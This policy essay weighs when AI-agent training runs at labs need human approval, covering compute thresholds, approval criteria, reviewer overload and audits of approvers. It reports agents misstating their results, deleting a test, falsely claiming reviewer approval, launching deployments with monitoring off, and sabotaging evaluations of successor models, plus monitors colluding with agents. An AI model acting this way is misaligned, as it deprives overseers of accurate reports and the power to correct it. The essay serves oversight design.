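Heim and Koessler noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that there was no standard way to measure a model's training computation. The EU and California have since set partial standards. In both places, a company whose model crosses the training-compute threshold takes on duties such as risk assessment and reporting, but it does not need approval to train the model.

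Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the text of 27 July 2026 still contained this figure. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

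The guidelines come close to counting ancestry, since a company should generally include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. A company's own later fine-tuning counts as further development of the same model, so splitting the work into short runs does not reduce the total. If someone merges several sets of weights, the total includes the computation used to train each set. For privately generated data, the total includes discarded samples, so a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the computation for all 100.

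But the guidelines exclude the training of teacher models used in distillation and of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade attempts. They also allow a 30% error in the estimate, which in the example equals 30,000 runs.

Findings come under another exclusion, for computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The guidelines give exploratory research into more efficient training techniques as an example. When agents run the experiments, read the results and edit the recipe, humans may not have learnt anything. Read literally, the exclusion then does not apply, and the large run in the example counts as 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a researcher had read the results and made the same edits, the run would count as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below the threshold. The Commission probably didn't have automated researchers in mind in July 2025, and it could equally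 treat the agents' work as ordinary exploratory research. A company might also argue that a person who skimmed the agents' summary had learnt the lesson. This ambiguity needs to be resolved because it can determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's obligations if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so even all 100,000 runs, one after another, would not reach the limit. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, and the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the same series would cross after about 33,000 runs. The guidelines refer only to "the modification" and don't specify whether a long series of small changes counts as one.

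Pistillo and Villalobos recommended a limit of 15% for a US executive order that has since been revoked. They based this on their finding that fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original computation measurably improved a model's performance, by about 2%. On Llama, that limit would equal 57,000 runs. Either limit is reasonable for general capability, but far too high to catch the short fine-tunes that change a model's behaviour.

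California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the total in the example. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law as enacted, the count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A million runs of 10²⁰ FLOP on one model would therefore bring it to the threshold. The definition does not mention experiments on other models, teacher models or synthetic data, so it is less explicit than the EU guidelines about computation that contributes to the model indirectly. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this.

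### Cash deposits and peat bogs

Bank regulators faced the problem of splitting long before AI companies did. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a customer could avoid the report by making two deposits of $6,000. Banks must therefore treat the deposits as one transaction if they know that the deposits are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. A separate federal law against structuring makes it a crime to break up transactions to evade the report, even if the deposits are days apart.

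The daily rule combines two of the units above, the launcher and the period, and applies regardless of the customer's intent. A company could easily copy it. The words "on behalf of" would cover an agent that starts ten others. Because a company controls its own chips, it can know about every job, whereas a bank may not know about a customer's deposits elsewhere.

The law against structuring is much harder to copy because it depends on purpose. Karpathy's agent trained for five minutes at a time because short runs give quick feedback. An agent may also learn that small jobs start at once while large ones wait for a signature, and come to prefer small jobs because they finish sooner. It would then be splitting work because of the threshold, but without any plan to avoid review. An investigator might find no intent in the agent's transcript or the researcher's instructions, even though the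 work had gone ahead without the approval the company wanted.

The value of experiments also doesn't add up the way money does. Two deposits of 6,000 dollars are worth 12,000 dollars, but two experiments may be worth nothing, or one may be worth more than the next thousand.

An environmental case fits better here because it depended on a project's effects, not on whether anyone meant to avoid a rule. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, 1999), the EU Court of Justice considered Irish rules that required environmental assessments for projects such as peat extraction and new forests only above a certain area. The Court held that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by looking only at size and ignoring a project's nature and location, since even a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. Similarly, a short fine-tune of a company's strongest checkpoint can do serious damage despite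 its size.

The Court also objected that the rules did not account for cumulative effects. No peat-extraction project had undergone an assessment, even though small-scale extraction had become mechanised and more intensive, and valuable bogs were disappearing. Ireland did add up some projects over time, with a limit for new forests of 70 hectares over three years. But different developers could plant next to one another without any assessment if each stayed within that limit. A limit on each agent or team would fail in the same way, even if the company kept careful records.

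The comparison with peat cutting fits model weights better than it fits research findings. Peat cutting damages a particular bog, so it is clear which projects to consider together, and an assessor can measure how much of the bog is left. An assessor can likewise test a checkpoint after a series of fine-tunes and compare it with the original. Findings are harder to inspect, because they may be scattered over a thousand agents' notes, and their combined effect may not appear until somebody trains a model with them.

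## Which runs still warrant a human decision

A company that stops relying on size alone has to name the other properties of a run that call for a person's decision, and define each one precisely enough for software to check when an agent submits the job. Otherwise someone would have to read every submission to find the runs that need a decision.

### Seven criteria

| Criterion | When it applies | Where to check it |
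|---|---|---|
| Size and cost | The run, including restarts, exceeds a set number of FLOP or dollars | Records of the software that assigns chips |
| Starting model | The run loads weights that score at least as high as a named reference model on fixed tests | The checkpoint's stored list of parents |
| Training goal | The data or the scoring favours behaviour that company policy forbids in a working model | The data and scoring code, which someone has to read in unclear cases |
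| Role | The model will use tools, during training or afterwards, or will grade, monitor or direct other models | The permissions someone requests for it |
| Main recipe | Code, data, a setting or a checkpoint goes into the main recipe | Write access to the recipe |
| Reversibility | The company could not restore the earlier state, including everything built on the result, within a set time and cost | A record of every use of the result |
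| Controls | The run changes a metric, monitor, permission or budget that applies to other runs | Write access to those files and services |

The starting-model test separates toy models, which are too weak to do much harm whatever they learn, from frontier checkpoints. OpenAI's monitoring rules already work this way, with Sol as the reference model. Cheap models eventually become as capable as a fixed reference, so the test covers more runs every year and somebody has to decide when to raise the reference.

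The training goal is the hardest of the seven to check. Software can recognise a dataset that pairs harmful requests with helpful answers, but training on harmless-looking data can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. This may have happened to instruction-following in the study by Chen and colleagues.

How easily a mistake can be undone depends on when it is caught. If an agent adds a bad setting to the main recipe on Monday, a person can remove it in a minute on Tuesday. Once a ten-week pretraining run has used the setting, the only complete fix may be to retrain, which would cost about $53 million for a run the size of Llama 3.1's. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that greater automation could damage the AI supply chain in ways that are hard for people to spot and expensive to undo. These problems compound, because more work comes to depend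 on a flaw the longer it goes unnoticed.

All seven criteria are rough guides to what a mistake would cost. Asking a person is worthwhile when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the run would do serious harm, $d$ is the chance that the approver would recognise this and refuse, $L$ is the loss that no other safeguard would prevent, and $c$ is the cost of asking, including the delay. Suppose an hour's review costs 200 dollars and approvers recognise half of the harmful runs. The worst likely outcome of a five-minute ablation is 17 cents of wasted chip time and a misleading number, so the review could never pay for itself. If a run could cause 10 million dollars of damage, it pays as soon as the probability of that damage exceeds 1 in 25,000.

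Nobody can estimate $p$ that precisely, but the formula helps explain why size is a useful criterion for some runs and not for others. A larger pretraining run can waste more money and usually produces a more capable model, so size is a fair guide to $L$. It is a poor guide when the run starts from a model that is already capable.

### Lists of decisions and limits on agents

Pistillo and colleagues begin with decisions instead of runs. They want companies to disclose which go/no-go decisions they reserve for people, and they define the consequential ones as those whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong. Their examples are:

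- approving a costly pretraining run
- scaling up experiments
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening oversight of AI agents
- using a checkpoint as the basis for continued development
- approving, delaying or pausing development or deployment on the basis of risk assessments
- retiring or replacing a model

Only the first two items depend on size. Most of the others are decisions about adoption or about the controls on other work. The item on checkpoints is too broad for a company to use as written, because almost every fine-tune starts from some checkpoint. It makes more sense if it covers only checkpoints that become the starting point for the company's main line of models.

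The list overlaps with a classification that Epoch AI built for another purpose. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks, following the model of O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by the tasks they involve. The paper has separate entries for choosing the next experiment, deciding to commit large amounts of computation to a project, and deciding to put something into the main model. Epoch AI split a task wherever AI might plausibly take over one part much earlier than another. It was especially careful with tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training method, because people disagree about how good AI is at them.

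A company can therefore let agents make the first of those decisions and keep the other two. Karpathy's loop already works this way, with the agent choosing every experiment and a person deciding what to do with the results. Pistillo and colleagues point out, however, that the classification has no entry for relaxing the monitoring of agents. That omission is reasonable in a tool for measuring how much research AI does, but if a company used the same list to decide what needs approval, agents could loosen their own controls without asking.

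Other proposals set limits according to how independently an agent works. A RAND perspective by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, published in October 2026, treats an agent's level of autonomy as one determinant of how much oversight it needs, according to Pistillo and colleagues. (RAND is an American policy research organisation. Steratore argues in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) that now is the time to prepare for increasingly advanced systems.)

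Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an opinion piece on a Chinese technology site, turns the same idea into five tiers:

| What the AI does | What the piece would require |
|---|---|
| Ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| Forms its own hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Limits on resources and permissions; outside testing |
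| Carries out most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audits |
| Improves itself in a complete loop | No unsupervised development; the strictest safeguards and joint international assessment for every experiment |

The piece adds four "gates", which govern what agents may modify, which resources they may use, whether one system may both make and judge a change, and what the company may deploy. People would have to approve all major changes at the last gate.

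The tiers are hard to apply. Karpathy's agent optimises towards a fixed goal, which puts it in the second tier, but it can also propose its own ideas and rewrite the whole design of the model, which puts it in the third. If the third tier applies, an overnight experiment on one chip would need outside testing. Autonomy also describes the agent rather than the run, so it can't distinguish an ablation from the retraining of a monitor when the same agent launches both.

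Autonomy is more useful for deciding how much an agent may do before it has to ask. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how much computation agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion, along with their access to training runs and to the tests that companies use to evaluate models. They would count groups of agents that can coordinate as well as single agents. This matters because small allowances add up. If each of 30,000 agents may use ten chip-hours a day, at a cost of 20 dollars per agent, together they could spend 600,000 dollars a day and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 23 days without asking anyone.

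The criteria for requiring a human decision include access because an agent's influence depends on more than its budget. An agent that speeds up code on AI chips can affect how efficiently models run. With the same number of chips, an automated researcher that designs new models and works on aligning their successors could influence how the company trains and evaluates the next generation.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report this figure, but a company could also use it as a limit. An agent that planned 100 runs would then have to ask a person for more chips before continuing to 10,000. The limit would not stop a single run that uses little compute but damages something important.

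Governments have so far left these choices largely to companies. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says it does not want to mandate requirements. It is offering its expertise to an industry-wide effort on best practice, which could later inform formal standards. The paper also says that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage them. If risks do emerge that early, a decision at release comes too late for some of them. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring adds that the potential harm from an agent's mistakes grows with its access and with the stakes of its task. Both factors are closer to the role criterion than to the size of a training run.

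In the amended registration statement for its share offering, filed on 2 November 2026, Anthropic said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research. Pistillo and colleagues, who quote the filing, note that the company has not specified which decisions. The filing also says Anthropic may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, so the company could need to specify them fairly soon.

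### Eight cases

The table applies the criteria to eight invented cases. The frontier model in these cases is the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and the prices and chip speeds are the same as those assumed earlier.

| Case | Training computation and chip cost | Should a person decide? | Criteria that settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A five-minute ablation on a toy model | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, 17 cents | No | None applies |
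| The thousandth such run in a sweep, a series that tries many settings | The same; 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 167 dollars for the whole sweep | No, if the agent is within its budget | None applies |
| A fine-tune that removes a frontier model's refusals | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 34 dollars | Yes, before the run | Starting model, training goal |
| An RL run with tools on a frontier checkpoint | 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, 4,500 dollars | Yes, before the run | Starting model, role |
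| Training a deliberately misaligned frontier model for study | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 340 dollars | Yes, before the run | Starting model, training goal |
| Retraining a monitor of 3 billion parameters | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 2.50 dollars | Yes, before it replaces the old one | Controls |
| Merging twenty accepted changes into the main recipe | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP and 1,500 dollars for a joint test | Yes, once for all twenty | Main recipe |
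| Putting a new checkpoint to work as a researcher | None | Yes, before it starts work | Role |

The two fine-tunes use 10 million and 100 million tokens, and the RL run uses 100,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would let all eight through without approval, since together they use less than 1/2,000 of that amount. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the sweep uses 67 times as much computation as the monitor but has less need for a human decision. If the company counts a sweep as one run, any threshold low enough to cover the monitor would also cover the sweep. If it counts the runs separately, the threshold would have to fall to about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and ordinary 50-minute ablations on one chip would also need approval. No threshold would cover the new researcher, because putting a checkpoint to work involves no training.

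In the sweep, the thousandth run can do no more harm than the first, so a run's place in a series usually shouldn't affect whether it needs approval. The number of runs matters if someone later wants to adopt the best result, because the best of a thousand needs more retesting than the best of ten. The agent should therefore report how many runs it made, but nobody has to approve them one by one.

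Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals, the trained habit of declining harmful requests, is a normal part of safety work. Testers often need a version that doesn't refuse, because refusals can hide what the model can do. The approver therefore has to decide where the checkpoint will be stored, who can use it and when someone will delete it. If a researcher does the same fine-tuning on a small model that anyone can download, there is little to approve, because anyone else could do it too.

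Runs that deliberately train misaligned models need human approval before they start, because a clear label and separate storage have to be in place by then. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had intentionally made misaligned, such as one called Hacker-Opus. If somebody copied such a model into the wrong folder, the usual tests might not reveal the mistake before the model was used. These experiments may still be very valuable, because they can show that the tests don't work.

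The RL run is in the table mainly because the model can act during training. Ordinary pretraining of a small model with the same number of FLOP would be much less worrying. Cutting the RL run to five minutes would use less compute but leave the model with the same tools. There would be less reason to require human approval for a run that only scored answers to maths questions, without tools or network access, and one decision could reasonably cover a long series of such runs.

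Suppose 1,000 agents misbehave in a month, 900 in a common way and 100 in a rare way. The old monitor catches 95% of both kinds. The new one catches 99% of the common cases and 80% of the rare ones. The total caught rises from 950 to 971, so a program that compared totals would accept the new monitor, even though the number of rare cases missed rises from 5 to 20. If the rare kind is an agent switching off its own monitoring, that is a bad trade, and a person should decide whether to accept it.

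Pistillo and colleagues reserve for humans the decisions that weaken oversight. But retraining a monitor is normally meant to strengthen it, and nobody knows whether it will strengthen or weaken the monitor until the tests are finished. The rule should therefore cover any replacement of a monitor, including apparent improvements. The danger is real, since Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

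Twenty changes can each pass their own test and still cause a problem when merged. Suppose each one lowers the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests by 0.4 percentage points, and the test can detect only drops of 2 points or more. All twenty pass, but together they lower the rate by 8 points if the effects add up. A joint test would detect this drop, and the person deciding needs that result. One decision on the whole batch is therefore better than twenty separate ones, and it also takes less work.

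Using a checkpoint as a researcher is probably the most consequential of the eight. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent influences the training of its successor and sabotages the evaluations that would reveal the problem. Each generation could then pass its faults to a more capable one. The approver can limit this risk by deciding what the new researcher is allowed to do, as well as whether to use the checkpoint at all. The researcher could at first read results without launching runs, then receive a small budget for runs on toy models, and only later work on frontier checkpoints.

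### The case for approving only adoption

One proposal would let agents launch small runs freely and require human approval only for adopting the results. This would fit how companies work now. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* on the automation of AI research says that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

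Approving only the changes that Karpathy's agent found worth keeping would require about 20 human decisions instead of about 700. The approver would also have scores, code and, on request, repeat runs to judge by, whereas before a run there is only the agent's guess about what might happen. A company can enforce this approval rule with ordinary software that stops agents from changing the main recipe without a person's signature.

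Approving every run in advance would greatly slow research. If Karpathy's agent had to wait an hour for permission before each five-minute run, 700 runs would take 32 days instead of two and a half. If only the 20 winners needed approval, at an hour each, the wait would add at most 20 hours, and much less if someone reviewed them together.

Pistillo and colleagues explain the wider effect with Amdahl's law, a formula that originally described how much a computer program gains from running on many processors. Let $h$ be the share of a project's original time that human decisions take, and suppose agents do everything else $s$ times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

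$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

With $s = 20$, the overall speedup is 4.2 if human decisions took 20% of the original time, 6.9 if they took 10%, and 20 if people make no decisions. Removing the last tenth therefore gains much more than removing the tenth before it, so a company's incentive to drop the remaining approvals grows as it removes others. A company with a slow approval rule may drop it to compete with a company that has none.

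Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. This figure overstates how much approval slows work, because people may be away from their desks or thinking about what to ask next, and one person can have several sessions open. Still, it suggests that human attention is already a serious constraint.

Safety research would lose time too. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues needed about 150 attempts per alignment failure, nearly all on small open models that posed little danger. A rule based on the training goal could delay safety researchers more than their colleagues, because they deliberately train models to deceive or to comply with harmful requests, while improving a model's coding rarely requires alarming data. If approvals took a week, the company might have stronger models and fewer experiments on how they fail.

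### What can go wrong before adoption

The main objection is that some runs can do harm even if nobody adopts the result. A model in an RL run can use its tools during training. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, people began reviewing the alert quickly, but Pistillo and colleagues report that the company took another 2.5 hours to kill the run. That is long enough for 30 consecutive five-minute runs. OpenAI's newer automatic stops reduce this risk but don't remove it, because they depend on the monitors detecting the problem.

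A checkpoint can also be dangerous as soon as it is saved. A frontier model that doesn't refuse requests is useful to a thief even if the company has no plans for it, and deleting the company's copy after a failed experiment doesn't remove a stolen one.

Approval at adoption also works only if adoption is visible. An agent that finds a slightly better checkpoint in shared storage may start using it without anyone filing a request. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* raises the possibility that agents deliberately create an unauthorised internal deployment for dangerous purposes. The software that serves models can partly address this by refusing unsigned checkpoints. Findings are harder to control this way, because once an agent has posted a useful trick on a shared forum, a thousand others can build on it before anyone proposes adding it to the main recipe.

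Changes to metrics and monitors also need a human decision before other runs rely on them, even under a rule that otherwise lets small runs proceed without one. If an agent changed the metric last week, a high score today may mean nothing, and the approver would have no reason to doubt it.

An approver sees only the proposals that agents choose to make. Pistillo and colleagues worry that agents with control over the research agenda could steer a company towards model designs that are hard to monitor, or waste its safety budget on useless experiments. Even if every proposal that came up for adoption were sound, the approver couldn't approve a better one that no agent chose to investigate. The concern is strongest if the agents are misaligned, but ordinary incentives, such as credit for lowering the loss, could also skew what they investigate.

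A person doesn't need to approve each of 700 ablations, because most of the danger before adoption comes from access that an ordinary small run doesn't need. A company could let agents launch any run that starts from a toy model, has no network connection, and cannot alter the metric, the monitors or the main recipe. Software would enforce those limits by default. A person would have to approve any run that loads frontier weights for a risky purpose, gives a model tools during training, or changes a control. Adoption would still need separate approval.

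At the illustrative rate of 3,000 runs an hour used earlier, even 1% of runs being exceptions would mean 720 a day, far too many for OpenAI's full procedure, which includes a dissenting report and gives each senior leader a veto. The experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 involved more than 50 training sets in 60 hours. Approving each one separately would have required a decision about every 70 minutes, on almost the same question each time. One decision at the start could have covered them all, as long as it fixed the starting checkpoint, the kind of data Sonnet 5 could use and what could happen to the models afterwards.

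## When the approver does not really decide

A company can send the right runs to a person for approval and still leave the choice to an agent. If the agent wrote the proposal, ran the tests and summarised the results, the person may have little besides the agent's recommendation on which to base a decision.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. If a chief executive has the right to choose a supplier but always accepts the purchasing manager's choice, the chief executive has formal authority and the manager has real authority.

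In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither of them picks blindly. A boss who finds the answer chooses the project. A boss who doesn't can either accept the subordinate's recommendation or do nothing. In a simplified version that ignores the cost of finding out, the boss's expected gain is

$$pV + (1-p)\,q\,a\,V$$

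where $V$ is the value of a good project, $p$ and $q$ are the chances that the boss and the subordinate find out which project is best for them, and $a$ is the chance that the subordinate's favourite is also good for the boss.

Suppose an approver works out the best option in 10% of cases, an agent does so in 90%, and the agent's favourite suits the company 80% of the time. The approver then makes 10% of the decisions and the agent makes 81%. In the other 9%, neither knows enough to act. The company gets about 75% of $V$ on average, compared with 10% if the approver refused everything they had not worked out themselves. The better-informed party prevails because accepting its advice is usually sensible, even for a conscientious approver.

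That reasoning depends on $a$. In this version, a bad project gains nothing. If it instead loses $L$, signing an unexamined proposal is worthwhile only when $aV > (1-a)L$. When $a$ is 0.8, the possible loss must be less than four times the gain. The loss from an ablation that wastes 17 cents is far below that limit, but the loss from a monitor that misses sabotage is probably far above it. A company also has years of evidence about how closely its employees' interests match its own. It has much less evidence about agents, since standard tests did not distinguish a deliberately misaligned model from a normal one.

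Aghion and Tirole also showed that a boss with more subordinates has less time to learn about each one's work, and so gives up more real authority. People who supervise AI agents are an extreme case, because the agents can launch thousands of experiments.

People still hold formal authority over AI research. *rTaste* (2026), a test of how well agents judge research ideas, cites METR's assessment of agents inside four frontier companies. METR saw no sign that any of them left its research agenda or budget to agents. This does not show how often people accept an agenda or budget that an agent drafted.

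### Sixty thousand requests a day

If 30,000 agents each launch two runs a day (an assumed rate), a company that requires approval for every run gets 60,000 requests a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 10,000 hours a day, or 1,250 reviewers working eight hours each. At 200 dollars an hour, that costs 2 million dollars a day.

| Share of runs referred to a person | Requests a day | Reviewers needed at ten minutes each | Reviewers needed at one working day each |
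|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60,000 | 1,250 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 600 | 12.5 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 1.25 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 0.125 | 6 |

Referring one run in a thousand to a person solves the staffing problem, since two people could handle 60 short reviews. But software then decides the other 59,940 runs, so whoever writes the referral rule has real authority over them.

The approvers' job is also harder than it looks from the small number of requests, because most of the requests are for harmless runs. Suppose ten of the 60,000 runs are dangerous, and the software refers nine of them along with one in every thousand harmless runs. The approvers get 69 requests, of which 13% are dangerous. If the software instead refers one in every hundred harmless runs, they get about 609 requests, of which only 1.5% are dangerous. Somebody who approved all 609 without reading them would be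 right 98.5% of the time. It is therefore hard to tell from a high approval rate whether approvers are reading the requests carefully or rubber-stamping them.

Ten minutes of real attention 48 times a day is also a lot to ask. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, relays Kowalkiewicz's view that people just approve after about twenty such requests. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would reach the twentieth in just over three hours. The figure of twenty is a commentator's rule of thumb, not a measurement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more broadly that long reliance on AI wears away the skills that overseers need. If so, approvers would become less able to work out the answer for themselves over time, even if the number of requests stayed the same.

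### How much people review now

Companies don't publish how many experiments people approve, but they publish some figures on safety monitoring. These figures cover work that agents have already done, so they show how much agent activity people look at but not how well people decide what to approve. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's reports that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions went to people for review.

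At Anthropic, people review a smaller share. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is one in every 2,000 of those flagged and one in every one to two million overall. The count covers only the company's most-used internal platform and leaves out researchers who read their own agents' work. People therefore read more transcripts than this, but few of those readers are looking for misbehaviour.

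Reviewers could not easily absorb a sudden increase in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. A company would presumably assign more reviewers, though Pistillo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough in a severe incident.

Code review gives some idea of what happens to attention as output grows. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed open-source projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor came to submit 183% more code. Reviewers' comments per line fell by more than half, to 46% of the earlier rate on code with no detected AI use and 36% on code with AI use. Multiplying these figures together suggests that contributors get about as many comments as before, or slightly more,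 spread over nearly three times as much code. (The figures come from slightly different groups, so this is only approximate.)

Most code still gets a review. People reviewed about 80% of changes without detected AI use throughout the period, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 points lower. That gap disappears when each contributor is weighted equally. For accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools, the rate fell below 30%. The leading companies may differ from these open-source projects, and Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying he barely looks at raw code any more.

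### Following an agent without noticing

People sometimes give up real authority even when they have plenty of time. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains that experts who work with agents usually assume they still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

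Each specialist spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether its advisory service for farmers was worth keeping. The analysis required four choices and a final recommendation, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
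| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare how they changed over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight them | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue the service | Extend it to everyone |

Both options were defensible in every case. For each participant and each decision, the researchers flipped a coin to choose which option the agent would favour, without telling the participant. According to KIberblick's German report on the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

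On the four analytical choices, participants took the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, this would be 50%. Participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the other one. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

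The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much weaker, at 17 points, and could have been chance ($p = 0.069$). Yet the agents' randomly assigned preferences on the earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but it suggests that the agent influenced the outcome mainly through those earlier choices. Someone approving a training run is in a similar position if an agent has already chosen the metric, the baseline and which results to include.

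Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Greater expertise did not reliably protect them, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, although 50 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a similar result among estate agents, who relied on a manipulated asking price as heavily as students did. The students admitted relying on the price, but the estate agents mostly denied it.

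The 86% figure doesn't show how often experts would approve a bad proposal, because neither option was wrong and a participant therefore lost little by going along with the agent. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The agent did improve the work in other ways. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without it and 6% of those done with it, while the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

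The larger problem for a company is that many of its agents are copies of one model and share its preferences. The trial suggests that if a hundred analysts worked with agents that all favoured the same option, about 86 would choose it. An approver could mistake this for independent agreement.

### Results that approvers cannot take at face value

Agents usually produce the evidence as well as the recommendation, so an approver who looks at the evidence instead is still relying on the agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. Agents also falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. If the same rate held for experiments, an approver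 handling 60 requests a day would see about one seriously misleading report daily.

Asking several agents to check a result helps less if they tend to fail together. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, or even collude with them.

This greatly affects how far agreement between agents can be trusted. Suppose three agents each misreport a result 2% of the time, about the rate Zhang found. If they do so independently, all three misreport it in 0.0008% of cases. If the other two instead each agree with the first agent's false report 40% of the time (an assumed rate), all three misreport it in about 0.3% of cases, 400 times as often. This is a good reason to have checkers work separately and never see the first agent's report, so that they have less chance to copy it.

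An approver could also ask the agents which of their proposals is most promising. *rTaste* gave agents a recent paper and asked them to propose five inexpensive experiments, predict the outcomes and choose between them. On average, teams of agents did not propose measurably better experiments than single agents, and the agents did less well at judging their own proposals. An approver therefore has reason not to rely on an agent's ranking of its own ideas.

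### Planting flawed proposals

The most direct way to find out whether approvers exercise judgment is to send them proposals they ought to refuse. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies plant flawed proposals among the decisions reserved for people, and report the share that people override. American airport security does something similar by projecting images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

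Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors by inserting failures into real agent transcripts. No company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

A planted proposal for a training run could contain a result that depends on one lucky seed, or a new monitor that catches more cases overall but misses the dangerous ones. The company would have to prevent the run from starting even if somebody approves it. It would also have to count how often approvers refuse sound proposals, because a person who refuses everything would get a perfect score on the planted proposals.

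These tests need many decisions to produce a useful estimate. If approvers catch 16 of 20 planted proposals, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A team that signs 60 routine requests a day could easily include 20 planted ones in a month. That wouldn't work for senior leaders who approve one large run a month, because most of the proposals they read would be fake.

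People also pay more attention when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how well they normally do. The tests can include only flaws that someone has thought of, so an approver who catches every result that came from a lucky seed may still miss a problem that nobody at the company has imagined.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" to test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Independent auditors would work inside the company for months and choose a contribution, such as a dataset, a change to the training recipe or a finished set of experiments. A contribution can consist of hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it.

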